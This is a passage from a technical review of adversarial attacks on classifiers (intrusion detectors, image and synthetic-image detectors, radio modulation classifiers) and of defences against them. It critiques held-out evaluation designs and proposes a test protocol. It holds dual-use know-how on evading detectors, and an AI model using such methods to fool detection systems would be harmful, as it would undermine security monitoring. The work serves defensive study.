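| Lin and colleagues | U2R and R2L together | 0.6% to 12.7% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Msika and colleagues | DoS | 94.9% to 99.8% | 0% |
| Msika and colleagues | Distributed DoS | 97.1% to 99.9% | 0% to 47.1% |
| Msika and colleagues | Brute force | 95.6% to 99.9% | 0% to 1.9% |
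| Msika and colleagues | Infiltration | 95.4% to 100% | 0% to 5.8% |

The U2R and R2L result means little, because the detectors missed at least 87% of those attacks before any alteration. Lin and colleagues did not test the fourth category in their data, probes that scan a network for weaknesses. They assumed that DoS could represent both categories because both work through the network.

A generator trained on DoS attacks may not work on probes, because it is free to change the features that summarise the last 100 connections, and probes depend on those features. An attacker who used it on probes would have to restore the original values, which would undo some of the changes that had fooled the detector. An experiment on DoS attacks gives an idea of how much this could raise the detection rate. When Lin and colleagues kept some further features fixed, the rate rose from at most 1.6% to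 between 0.6% and 71%, depending on the detector.

NSL-KDD's test file contains some individual attacks that its training file lacks, so part of the DoS test was probably new to the generator, but Lin and colleagues publish only the total for DoS. The attack groups in SIGMA would also have allowed a held-out test. For instance, "Brute force" includes port scans and botnet traffic as well as password guessing, and Msika and colleagues could have trained without one of these and then tried to disguise it.

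Even a successful held-out test on this data would be weak evidence about attacks on radio or sensor signals. A traffic record is a row of summary statistics with no waveform. Neither generator's loss limits the size of the change, so every feature outside the functional ones can take any value in its range, whereas a radio attacker has to keep the whole perturbation weak. It's also unclear whether real traffic could produce the altered records, and Msika and colleagues say they cannot guarantee it.

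### New source classes in images

Image research offers better evidence, since the attacks there do add small perturbations to a measured input. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The generator takes an image and outputs a perturbed version. Its loss compares the classifier f's scores before and after the perturbation, and training maximises

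CE( f(x′) − f(x), y )

where x′ is the perturbed image and y the class of the original. The loss is large when the score of y has fallen relative to the scores of the other classes.

The paper is best known for a success rate of about 99%. The generator behind that figure was trained only on paintings, but the gradients used to train it came from surrogates that could already recognise all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

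Another experiment reduced this help by using ChexNet as the surrogate. ChexNet diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays and has no outputs for the ImageNet classes, but its training started from weights learned on ImageNet, so its gradients could still carry some information about those classes. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs whose predicted class changed when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 255.

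| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

All three generators did better than noise on all three classifiers, which suggests that some of the effect carries over to unfamiliar classes, though ChexNet's starting weights may have helped. The advantage varied widely, with the X-ray generator 17 points ahead of noise on VGG-19 but only 4 points ahead on ResNet-50. Because the perturbation limit applies to each pixel separately, the noise may have had less total energy than the generators' output, which could explain some of the advantage.

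The surrogate mattered at least as much as the training images. Naseer and colleagues trained two generators on the same paintings, one against a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and the other against ChexNet. The first changed 85.9% of VGG-19's predictions, and the second changed 47.1%. The surrogates differ in design as well as in training data, so the classes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a test that removes a class from the generator's training data but not from the surrogate's could greatly overstate how well the attack generalises.

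Noise also explains much of the X-ray generator's success rate of about 88% on VGG-19, the paper's most striking claim about unfamiliar data. The test used a limit of 32 instead of 10, and at 32, Gaussian noise alone changed 61% of the predictions.

In a supplement, Naseer and colleagues came closer to a proper held-out test. They split ImageNet into two non-overlapping sets of 500 classes, trained classifiers from scratch on each, and measured how well attacks transferred to unseen classes. Their chart of the results shows that their loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy. The experiment was meant to compare the two losses, not to measure how much an attack weakens when a class is missing.

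### Leaving out one image generator

The most recent held-out test appears in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (October 2026), which introduces Tricker, an attack network that alters synthetic images so that a detector accepts them as real. The categories are the sources of the images, such as BigGAN, an image-generating network. The researchers trained Tricker on images from every source but one, then used it to disguise images from the source they had left out.

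Recall is the share of synthetic images that a detector flags. In most cases, Tricker substantially reduced recall on images from a source absent from Tricker's training. It reduced recall much less for the detector D³ on images from BigGAN. The disguised images from unfamiliar sources were sometimes of higher quality than those from familiar ones.

This counts as an unseen source class here, and leaving out each source in turn is the right design. The task is easier than disguising a new modulation, because the detector has only two labels, real and synthetic, and Tricker is meant to avoid the same one for every source. A perturbation that hides the traces common to synthetic images would work on a new source without any information about it. A modulation classifier has a separate label for each class, so a perturbation that moves signals away from one class may move them towards another.

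### Unseen target classes in images

An unseen target class is harder, and a generator given only class labels should fail at it unless it also gets a sample of the new class. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested generators with and without such a sample in *Any Target Can be Offense*.

Their generator, GAKer, takes two images, the one to disguise and an example of the target class. A frozen surrogate with its final layer removed turns the example into a list of features, and the generator mixes these into its own processing of the first image. With F for the surrogate's features, x_s for the original image, x_t for the example and x′ for the output, training minimises

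d( F(x′), F(x_t) ) + 0.5 · d( F(x′ − x_s), F(x_t) )

where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of features. The first term makes the altered image resemble the target class inside the surrogate. The second does the same for the perturbation alone. No class label appears in the loss.

Sun and colleagues trained on 200 ImageNet classes as targets and tested on the other 800. A label-fed generator called HGN reached 87.06% on known target classes against its own surrogate, ResNet-50, and 0.05% on unseen ones. Unaltered images scored 0.03%, so HGN had essentially no ability to produce a new class. GAKer reached 96.61% on known classes and 41.69% on unseen ones. (The paper's text attributes the 41.69% to an attack on VGG-19, but its table gives 26.02% for that network.)

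The example image clearly helped, but the generator received it as features from a surrogate trained on all 1,000 classes. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) raise this objection in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* and argue that it largely explains GAKer's success on supposedly unknown classes. Their generator, CD-MTA, processes the example with an encoder that is trained together with the rest of the generator. Its loss compares features from a middle layer of the surrogate, where they are less specific to particular classes.

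The table gives success rates for generators trained against ResNet-50, with the same 200 known and 800 unseen classes in both studies.

| Classifier under attack | GAKer, known classes | GAKer, unseen classes | CD-MTA, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 96.61% | 41.69% | 63.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.36% | 23.05% | 56.90% |
| VGG-19 | 82.20% | 26.02% | 33.40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.95% | 23.80% | 34.64% |
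| Inception-v3 | 34.27% | 5.85% | 7.04% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 20.84% | 1.44% | 8.87% |

GAKer's success fell more sharply on unseen classes when the classifier was also unfamiliar. Its success on unseen classes was 43% of its success on known ones against the surrogate, but 7% against ViT, the unfamiliar classifier. These fractions are only a rough guide to how much the lack of training on the unseen classes reduced success, because they compare different classes, and some may be easier to imitate than others.

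The objection that Gonçalves and colleagues make against GAKer partly applies to CD-MTA too. Its surrogate had also learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the generator was trained on that surrogate's gradients. Their tests on other datasets are stricter, because neither the generator nor the surrogate had trained on the target dataset. On classifiers of bird species, cars and aircraft, CD-MTA's success rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.1%, while GAKer and a third method, CGNC, stayed below 2%. ImageNet also contains many birds and vehicles, so these classes were mostly new subtypes of objects it already covers.

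On three datasets with ten classes each, CD-MTA succeeded between 5.8% and 19.3% of the time. A classifier that gave the same answer to every image would produce a 10% success rate, averaged over the ten targets. The dataset of house-number photographs was the only one where CD-MTA's success rate was well above 10% with every surrogate.

Gonçalves and colleagues also checked where failed attacks end up. They targeted only unseen classes with each generator and looked at the images that the classifier got wrong. With random noise, about 20% of these images were assigned to the 200 known classes, as expected when those classes make up a fifth of the total. The share was about 30% for GAKer and CGNC, and about the same as noise for CD-MTA. The two older generators apparently still tended to produce the classes they were trained on, even when the example showed something else.

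### Why the image results may not carry over

Having too few known classes is probably the biggest obstacle. Sun and colleagues found that GAKer did poorly on unseen classes when it had only 10 or 50 known ones. With 500, its success rate against the surrogate was 49.45%. A generator trained on RadioML with one modulation left out has ten known classes, or fewer if the researcher also removes related ones. Fingerprinting is more promising in this respect because some datasets contain hundreds of devices.

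GAKer and CD-MTA also take as input the image they alter, but a radio intruder seldom has the signal in time to alter it this way. The intruder would have to use a generator that works from noise and perhaps an example of the target class. Neither image study tested a generator with those inputs.

Images reach the classifier unchanged, but a radio perturbation arrives with an unknown phase, and often with echoes and a shift in time. Training over random phases can make an attack robust for the classes in the training set, but nobody has measured whether this robustness extends to other classes. Such training could even improve transfer to unseen classes, because a perturbation that has to work at every phase can't depend on fine details of one signal, so it may rely on weaknesses that several classes share.

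Even among image classifiers, an attack's success depends heavily on the network it targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark study, found that generator-based attacks vary substantially in how well they transfer to other networks. One of them, TTP, did better against networks similar in design to its surrogate. A radio attacker who knows neither the receiver's network nor the class would face both difficulties.

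Attacks may transfer to unseen categories more easily for signals than for images, because the classes in a signal dataset often differ less than those in ImageNet. Two LoRa devices of the same make send the same preamble with slightly different flaws, whereas ImageNet includes classes as different as teapots and terriers. An attack method that fails on distant image classes might therefore still work on a new device, though this argument is much weaker for a new kind of modulation.

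### When only the classifier lacks the class

One radio study tests modulations that were missing from the classifier's training data, not a generator's. An open-set classifier can reject a signal as belonging to none of its classes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, trained four such classifiers on eight of the RadioML modulations, leaving out QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16. They perturbed signals of those three modulations so that the classifiers would accept them as known.

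The attacks are open-set versions of FGSM and PGD, with no generator. For two of the classifiers, the single-step attack is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ CE(p, y*))

where p stands for the classifier's scores and y* is the known class to which it already gives the highest probability. The minus sign makes the classifier more confident in that class, and therefore less likely to reject the signal. For the other two, the loss also covers the signal's reconstruction error or the output of a discriminator, because those classifiers use them to decide what to reject.

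The table gives the share of unknown signals that each classifier rejected, at an SNR of 18 dB and with ε = 0.06.

| Classifier | No attack | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 23.3% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| CenterLoss | 25.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CGDL | 33.3% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| OpenGAN | 33.7% | 16.9% | 8.6% |

The attack worked, but even without any perturbation, the classifiers accepted between two thirds and three quarters of the unknown signals as known. The choice of classes partly explains this error rate. QAM16 was unknown while the very similar QAM64 was known, and the phases of BPSK are among those of QPSK and 8PSK.

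Perturbations computed on one classifier often failed on another, and they backfired on CGDL. Perturbations computed on the other three classifiers raised the share of unknown signals that CGDL rejected from a third to between 56% and 74%. CGDL rejects signals that it can't reconstruct well, and a perturbation not designed to pass this check probably makes the signal harder to reconstruct.

The attack's strength is hard to judge because Yang and colleagues state only ε. If each window had unit energy, ε = 0.06 would make the perturbation about as strong as the signal. If each window had an average power of one, the PSR would be about −21 dB. It would be close to +20 dB by the conversion that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found for the stored RadioML amplitudes. In the first and last cases, the perturbation would be far too strong to stay hidden.

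At every power level, the attacker computed a separate gradient for each QPSK, 8PSK or QAM16 signal. The classifier's training data excluded these classes, but the attacker had access to the signals. The experiment therefore tests whether perturbations can defeat a rejection rule. It does not test whether a generator can handle a class that was absent from its own training.

### A valid test for radio

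The missing experiment needs no new hardware or data. On RadioML, a researcher could run it as follows.

1. Train the target classifier on all eleven modulations. For the attack, keep only test signals that it labels correctly.
2. For a chosen class C, train one generator on all eleven classes and a second on the ten without C. Give both the same number of signals and the same number of updates.
3. Train the second generator's surrogate without C as well.
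4. Scale the output of both generators, and random noise, to the same power at the receiver.
5. Add each of the three to the test signals of C and measure the classifier's accuracy.
6. Repeat with every class in the role of C, at every noise level and with several random starting weights.

The generator trained on all classes, including C, shows what the attack can achieve on C. Without this comparison, a poor result on C could mean either that the generator doesn't generalise or that C is a robust class. For example, in *SafeAMC* (2021), a study of adversarial training for modulation classifiers, PAM4 was among the modulations that largely resisted an attack that misled the classifier on most others.

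Random noise shows how much of the damage comes from power alone. The noise should occupy the same frequencies as the perturbation, because otherwise a receiver's filter would weaken one more than the other. A universal perturbation computed without C would be another useful comparison. If this fixed waveform did as well on C as the second generator, using a generator would not have improved generalisation.

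Training a third generator without signals of C, but against a surrogate whose classes include C, would show how much information about C leaks through the surrogate. The results of Naseer and colleagues suggest that it could be a lot. The leak can also hurt the attack. In the linear example, the surrogate's classes included the missing class, and the generator learned to push signals into that class.

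The researcher should hold out similar classes together, as well as one class at a time. Under attack, the classifier in *SafeAMC* mostly confused modulations with similar constellation diagrams, the patterns of amplitude and phase that a modulation uses. After adversarial training, it could no longer tell two of the high-order modulations apart under attack. The groups to hold out are QAM16 with QAM64, QPSK with 8PSK, and the three analog modulations.

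Including close relatives of the held-out category in training doesn't always make the test easier. A generator trained with QAM64 but without QAM16 may learn that the quickest way to cause an error is to make QAM64 look like QAM16. Adding the same perturbation to a QAM16 signal could then make the classifier favor the correct label more strongly. Comparing the single and group hold-outs would reveal this effect.

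When the target is an unseen class C, the researcher would instead count how many signals from other classes the classifier labels as C under the attack, and compare this with the count under noise. The researcher should also report how many examples of C the generator received at the time of the attack.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the classifier's accuracy on the held-out class is 70% under random noise, 20% under the generator trained on all classes and 45% under the generator trained without that class. With A for accuracy, the share of the attack's effect that survives the hold-out is

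R = (A_noise − A_held-out) / (A_noise − A_full) = (70 − 45) / (70 − 20) = 0.5

Measured against the noise baseline, half the effect remains. Leaving out that baseline would make the transfer look stronger. If accuracy was 90% with no perturbation and the researcher measured both drops from there, the result would be (90 − 45) / (90 − 20), or 64%. The extra 14 points reflect damage that any disturbance of that power would have done.

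Other outcomes are easy to interpret on the same scale.

| Accuracy under the held-out generator | R | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | The missing class cost the attack nothing |
| 45% | 0.5 | Half of the effect carried over |
| 70% | 0 | The generator did no better than noise |
| 80% | −0.2 | The perturbation did less harm than noise |

These accuracies come from a limited number of signals. RadioML has 1,000 signals for each modulation and noise level, so a 20% test set has 200 for each. An accuracy p measured on n signals has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 percentage points for p near 50% and n = 200.

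R combines three such measurements, so it is less certain than any of them. If each accuracy came from a separate set of 200 signals, R would have a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.66. That interval rules out complete success and complete failure, but it is too wide to distinguish an R of a third from an R of a half. Using the same 200 signals in all three conditions would usually narrow it, because a signal that is hard to misclassify in one condition tends to be hard in the others. Pooling the ten noise levels from 0 to 18 dB would reduce the standard error of each accuracy to about 1.1 points.

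R is unreliable where the full attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than noise does. At a very low SNR, accuracy might be 15% under noise and 10% under the fully trained generator. This 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so dividing by it could make R far too large or too small. The three accuracies should therefore appear alongside R at every SNR.

With eleven classes and twenty noise levels, the full test has 220 results, and about eleven of the 95% intervals would miss the true value by chance. An attack that seems to transfer perfectly to one modulation at a single noise level would therefore be weak evidence of transfer. Adding more test signals also does not reduce the differences between training runs. Two generators trained on the same data from different starting weights may find different perturbations that work equally well on the ten known classes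 but quite differently on the eleventh.

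## Tests of defences on attack types absent from their training

A receiver trained to resist one method of attack may fail against another. The recent radio studies below tested their defences on gradient attacks and similar methods, but not on a generator's output. Evidence that a defence withstands FGSM or PGD does not show that it would stop a generator's attacks.

### Why a defence might carry over

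Adversarial training solves a nested problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Adversarial training alternates between an inner search for the worst perturbation δ within the limit ε and an outer step that adjusts the weights θ so that the classifier labels the perturbed signal correctly. If the inner search always found the worst perturbation, no other attack held to the same limit, including a generator, could do more damage to the training signals.

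In practice, adversarial training uses a few steps of PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation. Attacks also differ in what they limit, such as the change to each number or the total energy of the perturbation. If training lets each of the 2,048 numbers in a window change by up to 0.16, an attack with the same total energy concentrated in a sixteenth of those numbers can change each of them by 0.64, four times the training limit. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training does relatively well when the test uses the same attack as training.

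Denoising, also called purification, is meant to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. The denoiser is trained only on natural signals, so it is not tuned to any particular attack. It should work on any perturbation that looks unlike a signal, but it could fail to remove one that makes a QPSK signal look like a natural 8PSK signal.

Image research gives some support for this. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) tested purification with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise, against perturbations of an image's pixels and of its frequency spectrum. Four kinds of perturbation had cut one classifier's accuracy from 77% to between 1% and 13%. Purification raised it to between 64% and 67% for all four, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about seven points.

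A rejecting classifier gives no answer when its best score is low. An anomaly detector is a separate model of normal signals that flags whatever doesn't fit. Neither needs examples of attacks, but both depend on perturbed signals being unusual in some way. Rejection fails when the perturbation produces a confident wrong answer, and anomaly detection fails when the perturbation is too weak to make the signal look abnormal.

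### A denoiser trained on clean signals

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, tested a denoiser against seven attacks, the widest range in these radio studies. They adapted Just image Transformers (JiT), a method in which a network learns to predict a clean image directly from a noisy one. Training mixes a clean signal x with Gaussian noise n:

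x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·n

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean signal. The network takes x_t and t and estimates the clean signal as x̂. Its loss simplifies to ‖x̂ − x‖² / (1 − t)², so errors count most when there is little noise.

In use, the received signal goes straight into the network with a fixed value of t, the start time. A lower value makes the network treat the signal as noisier and change it more. The classifier then receives the network's output.

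The experiments used RadioML 2018.01A, a later dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 complex samples per signal, at an SNR of 10 dB. The seven attacks were PGD, BIM, MIM, AutoAttack, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NES. BIM is iterative FGSM and gave results close to PGD's. MIM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, and AutoAttack combines four methods. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that causes an error, and NES estimates gradients from queries. The table gives the accuracy after denoising, with the strongest version of each attack unless marked otherwise.

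| Test signals | Start time 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.4% |
| PGD, weakest version | 39.0% | 45.0% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| PGD | 36.7% | 38.6% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| MIM | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack | 27.2% | 34.7% | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| DeepFool | 34.2% | 50.5% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 36.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
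| NES | 35.3% | 41.9% | 43.0% | 45.8% |

The denoiser did best against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. These attacks push a signal only just across the classifier's boundary, so a small correction can undo them. MIM was the hardest attack to remove.

The best start time also depends on the attack. It is about 0.8 against weak PGD and 0.9 or higher against DeepFool. Liu and colleagues chose 0.850 by weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, so attack results probably influenced the choice, although they describe it as made without information about the attack. The best value against a generator-based attack is unknown.

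For comparison, they also tested adversarial training by fine-tuning the classifier on PGD examples. At a start time of 0.850, the denoiser was more accurate than adversarial training under every attack. It reached 60.1% under the strongest DeepFool attack, compared with 30.2% for adversarial training, and 61.3% under the strongest Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 32.1%. The smallest margin under MIM was about one percentage point, or 4% in relative terms. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

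Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks, but their figures support only the weaker claim that it performed poorly against every attack tested. They report that the denoiser's accuracy under PGD, the attack used in training, was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms than the retrained classifier's. This puts the classifier's accuracy at 35% or less under weak PGD and 31% or less under strong PGD, about as bad as its results on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The large gaps between the two defences come mostly from how easily the denoiser removes very small perturbations.

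The proposed explanation for the denoiser's success is also open to doubt. It is that clean signals lie on a low-dimensional surface and the network projects perturbed signals back onto it. At an SNR of 10 dB, however, every "clean" signal contains random noise with a tenth of the signal's power, spread over all 2,048 dimensions. The network may have learned something useful even if no such surface exists.

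At a start time of 0.700, the classifier did slightly better on signals perturbed by weak PGD than on clean ones. This suggests that the attacker computed the perturbations on the classifier alone, because an attack on the classifier and denoiser together should not help the classifier. Liu and colleagues describe no attack through the denoiser.

### A bottleneck of discrete codes

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) limits how much information about a signal can reach the classifier. An encoder turns the signal into 64 lists of numbers, and a quantiser replaces each list with one of 128 stored lists, called codewords. Each choice of codeword takes seven bits, so a window of 1,024 complex samples shrinks to 64 × 7 = 448 bits.

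Quantisation completely removes a perturbation that leaves the choice of codewords unchanged, whichever method produced it, but a perturbation that changes a codeword can have a large effect. The distinction is slightly less sharp for the quantiser here, because it draws codewords at random and only favours the nearest.

The defence has two versions. In the first, a decoder rebuilds the waveform from the codewords and passes it to an ordinary classifier. In the second, the classifier works directly on the codewords. Training encourages both to discard detail that their task doesn't need, and neither is trained on adversarial signals.

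The test covered six types of waveform at high SNR, attacked with FGSM and PGD. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33%, while the accuracy of the classifier with built-in codewords was about 90%. Rebuilding the waveform before classifying it gave more than 95% accuracy for small and medium perturbations. A similar autoencoder without codewords reached 54% under PGD and 84% under FGSM, so the discrete codewords seem to help.

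These are strong results on a fairly easy problem. The six waveforms include 2FSK, 16PSK and OFDM, which differ from each other far more than QAM16 and QAM64 do, and a coarse code can preserve such large differences. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic leave a wider range of attacks to future work. They also state that their attacks do not cover transmission over the air, and they consider an attacker who alters stored data or data moving between parts of a network.

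### Training on many attacks

Another approach is to train on so many attacks that a new one is unlikely to differ much from them. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, paired each of five attack methods with each of eleven surrogate networks, then trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five. The methods were FGSM, PGD, MIM, Carlini-Wagner, and Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation.

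They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt well. For each pair, a copy of the classifier first takes a few training steps on some of the perturbed signals:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_support(θ)

The program then measures the adapted copy's loss on other signals with the same kind of perturbation and changes the original weights to reduce it:

θ ← θ − β ∇L_query(θ′)

The second step rewards weights from which a little training goes a long way.

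The classifier was trained on RadioML 2016.10a and attacked on RadioML 2018.01A, using seven modulations that both datasets contain. Changing datasets makes the test harder because the channel changes along with the attack. The table gives the share of signals misclassified.

| Training on the first dataset | No adaptation | Adapted with 5 labelled signals per class | Adapted with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
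| None | 85.7% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

The first figure equals the result of guessing at random among seven classes. Adaptation also uses unlabelled signals from the new dataset and trains the network to extract features that look the same in both datasets.

Meta-learning clearly helped, but the attacks were less novel than Owfi and colleagues suggest when they call them completely unseen. Each attack pairs a method with a surrogate. Every method appears in eleven pairs, one for each surrogate, and they held out only five pairs in total, so at least six pairs for every method remained in training. All five pairs for one surrogate could have been held out, but they do not list which pairs they chose.

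The results therefore show resistance to new combinations of familiar methods and networks. The adapted classifiers had a further advantage because the signals used for adaptation already contained the attacker's perturbations. Only the column without adaptation reports performance on a combination new to the classifier.

### Rejecting weak scores

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, let the receiver refuse to answer. Their paper appeared in June 2025 but cites nothing after 2020, so the work is probably several years older. They took the features from the last hidden layer of VT-CNN2 and trained a support vector machine on them. The score for each class is

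S(ξ) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖² ) + b

where ξ holds the features of the received signal and ξᵢ those of selected training signals. Each term shrinks towards zero as ξ moves away from ξᵢ, so a signal unlike any in training gets only the constant b. The receiver rejects the signal if its best score is below a threshold S₀. They set S₀ to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would have classified correctly.

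Zhang and colleagues give the clearest example of an attacker who knows the defence. They recomputed the universal perturbation against the combined system. The attacker goes through 50 signals and, for each one on which the attack still fails, adds to the perturbation the smallest change that makes the system give a wrong answer with a score above S₀. The score must exceed this threshold because a wrong answer that the system rejects doesn't count as a success.

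On RadioML 2016.10a, at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the rejecting system was almost 20% more accurate than the undefended network, which was attacked with a perturbation computed against it. Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they counted a rejected attack as a correct answer. If they did, the receiver may have avoided many errors without identifying the modulation.

Of the attacks in these tests, a universal perturbation most resembles the output of a noise-fed generator, so the result gives some reason to expect rejection to help against generators too. But this attacker used 50 signals to find one waveform, and a generator trained on thousands might find waveforms that keep the scores high.

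Two related studies added to the same defence. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* combined rejection with Gaussian noise in training and with label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) added adversarial training and improved on that version with real radio signals. It concludes that the attacker will need more transmission power. This is useful because extra power makes an intruder easier to detect.

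### Generators on the defender's side

Two studies from 2022 used GANs for defence. Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks*, first tried a single generator, but it sometimes failed to produce all the modulations. They then trained one for each of BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16. When a signal r arrives, the receiver searches for the generator Gᵢ and input h that come closest to it:

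min over i and h of ‖Gᵢ(h) − r‖²

The classifier receives the generated signal instead of r. The generators learned from clean signals, so they should have difficulty reproducing the perturbation.

At an SNR of 30 dB, the defence brought accuracy under attack to about 81%, and accuracy on 8PSK rose from 9% to about 70%. The classifier had reached about 99% without an attack. The result is evidence about only one simple attack, untargeted FGSM computed on a surrogate. An attacker could also exploit the search by moving a QPSK signal closer to something the 8PSK generator can produce, which would make the defence choose the wrong modulation.

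In *GAN-Based Detection of Adversarial EM Signal Waveforms*, Gkelias and Leung trained a detector on one type of radar pulse and tested whether it would flag other types. An autoencoder compresses the signal and rebuilds it, and a second encoder compresses the rebuilt signal. The anomaly score is the distance between the two compressed versions, which should be small only for familiar signals.

The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar signal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5. At an SNR of −18 dB, the AUROC was 0.981 after training on frequency-swept pulses and 0.999 after training on Barker-coded pulses, but 0.832 after training on plain rectangular pulses. When the unfamiliar signals also included five communication modulations, the AUROC of the detector trained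 on rectangular pulses ranged from 0.776 to 0.995, depending on the noise.

This is a proper held-out test, but it holds out a class of waveform and involves no adversarial perturbation. A perturbed radar pulse would still be mostly a radar pulse. The AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold. A working receiver would have to choose one without examples of the unfamiliar signals, which Gkelias and Leung leave to future work.

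### Held-out attacks on processors

The best held-out test of a generator used for defence comes from computer hardware. In *EVAX*, Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) set out to detect attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit a processor's shortcuts to leak secret data. The results date from the 2022 MICRO conference, although a copy of the paper went online in November 2026.

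The detector reads 145 counters of processor events, such as cancelled memory loads. It is a single layer of weights, simple enough to run in hardware. To harden the detector, a class-conditioned GAN was trained to produce extra samples. Its generator receives random numbers and the name of an attack type, and outputs a plausible set of counter values. The detector was then retrained on the real and generated samples together.

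Each round of testing left one attack out of the training data for both the GAN and the detector. The table compares the share of attack samples detected by EVAX with the share detected by PerSpectron, an earlier detector of the same kind.

| Attack left out | PerSpectron | EVAX | EVAX after training on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa | 38% | 98% | not reported |
| FlushConflict | 63% | 97% | not reported |
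| DRAMA | evaded detection | 99% | not reported |
| RDRAND covert channel | not reported | 95% | not reported |
| MicroScope | not reported | data leaked before detection | 99.3% |
| Leaky Buddies | not reported | data leaked before detection | 99.0% |
| SMotherSpectre | not reported | data leaked before detection | 99.7% |

Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues explain that the three attacks on which the detector failed share some counter patterns with the known ones, but not enough for it to react in time. Medusa, by contrast, is related to Meltdown, and other attacks of that family stayed in the training data. As with the LoRa devices, transfer seems to depend on how closely the missing category resembles the rest.

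It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the generator, because EVAX also uses 145 counters where PerSpectron uses 106. Twelve of the 145 are new combinations derived from the GAN. Every round used the same counters, so if the held-out attack influenced their selection, some information about that attack remained in the detector. The generator also outputs a list of counts, like the network-traffic records, so the percentages cannot be applied to radio.

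### Attackers who know the defence

The table brings together what each defence met in training and in testing.

| Study | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Any made by a generator? | Attack computed against the defended system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None for the denoiser, PGD for the baseline | PGD, BIM, MIM, AutoAttack, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, NES | No | None described |
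| Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic | None | FGSM, PGD | No | Yes for the built-in codewords, apparently not for the rebuilt waveform |
| Owfi and colleagues | 50 pairs of method and surrogate | 5 other pairs, same methods | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Universal perturbation | No | Yes |
| Shtaiwi and colleagues | None | Untargeted FGSM | No | No |
| Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues | All attack types but one, plus generated samples | The type left out | No | No |

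An attacker who knows the defence can still use an attack that ignores it, so accuracy under that attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack that takes the defence into account. The difference can be large. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested lightweight defences for AI agents that read images of web pages. When the attacker optimised through the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

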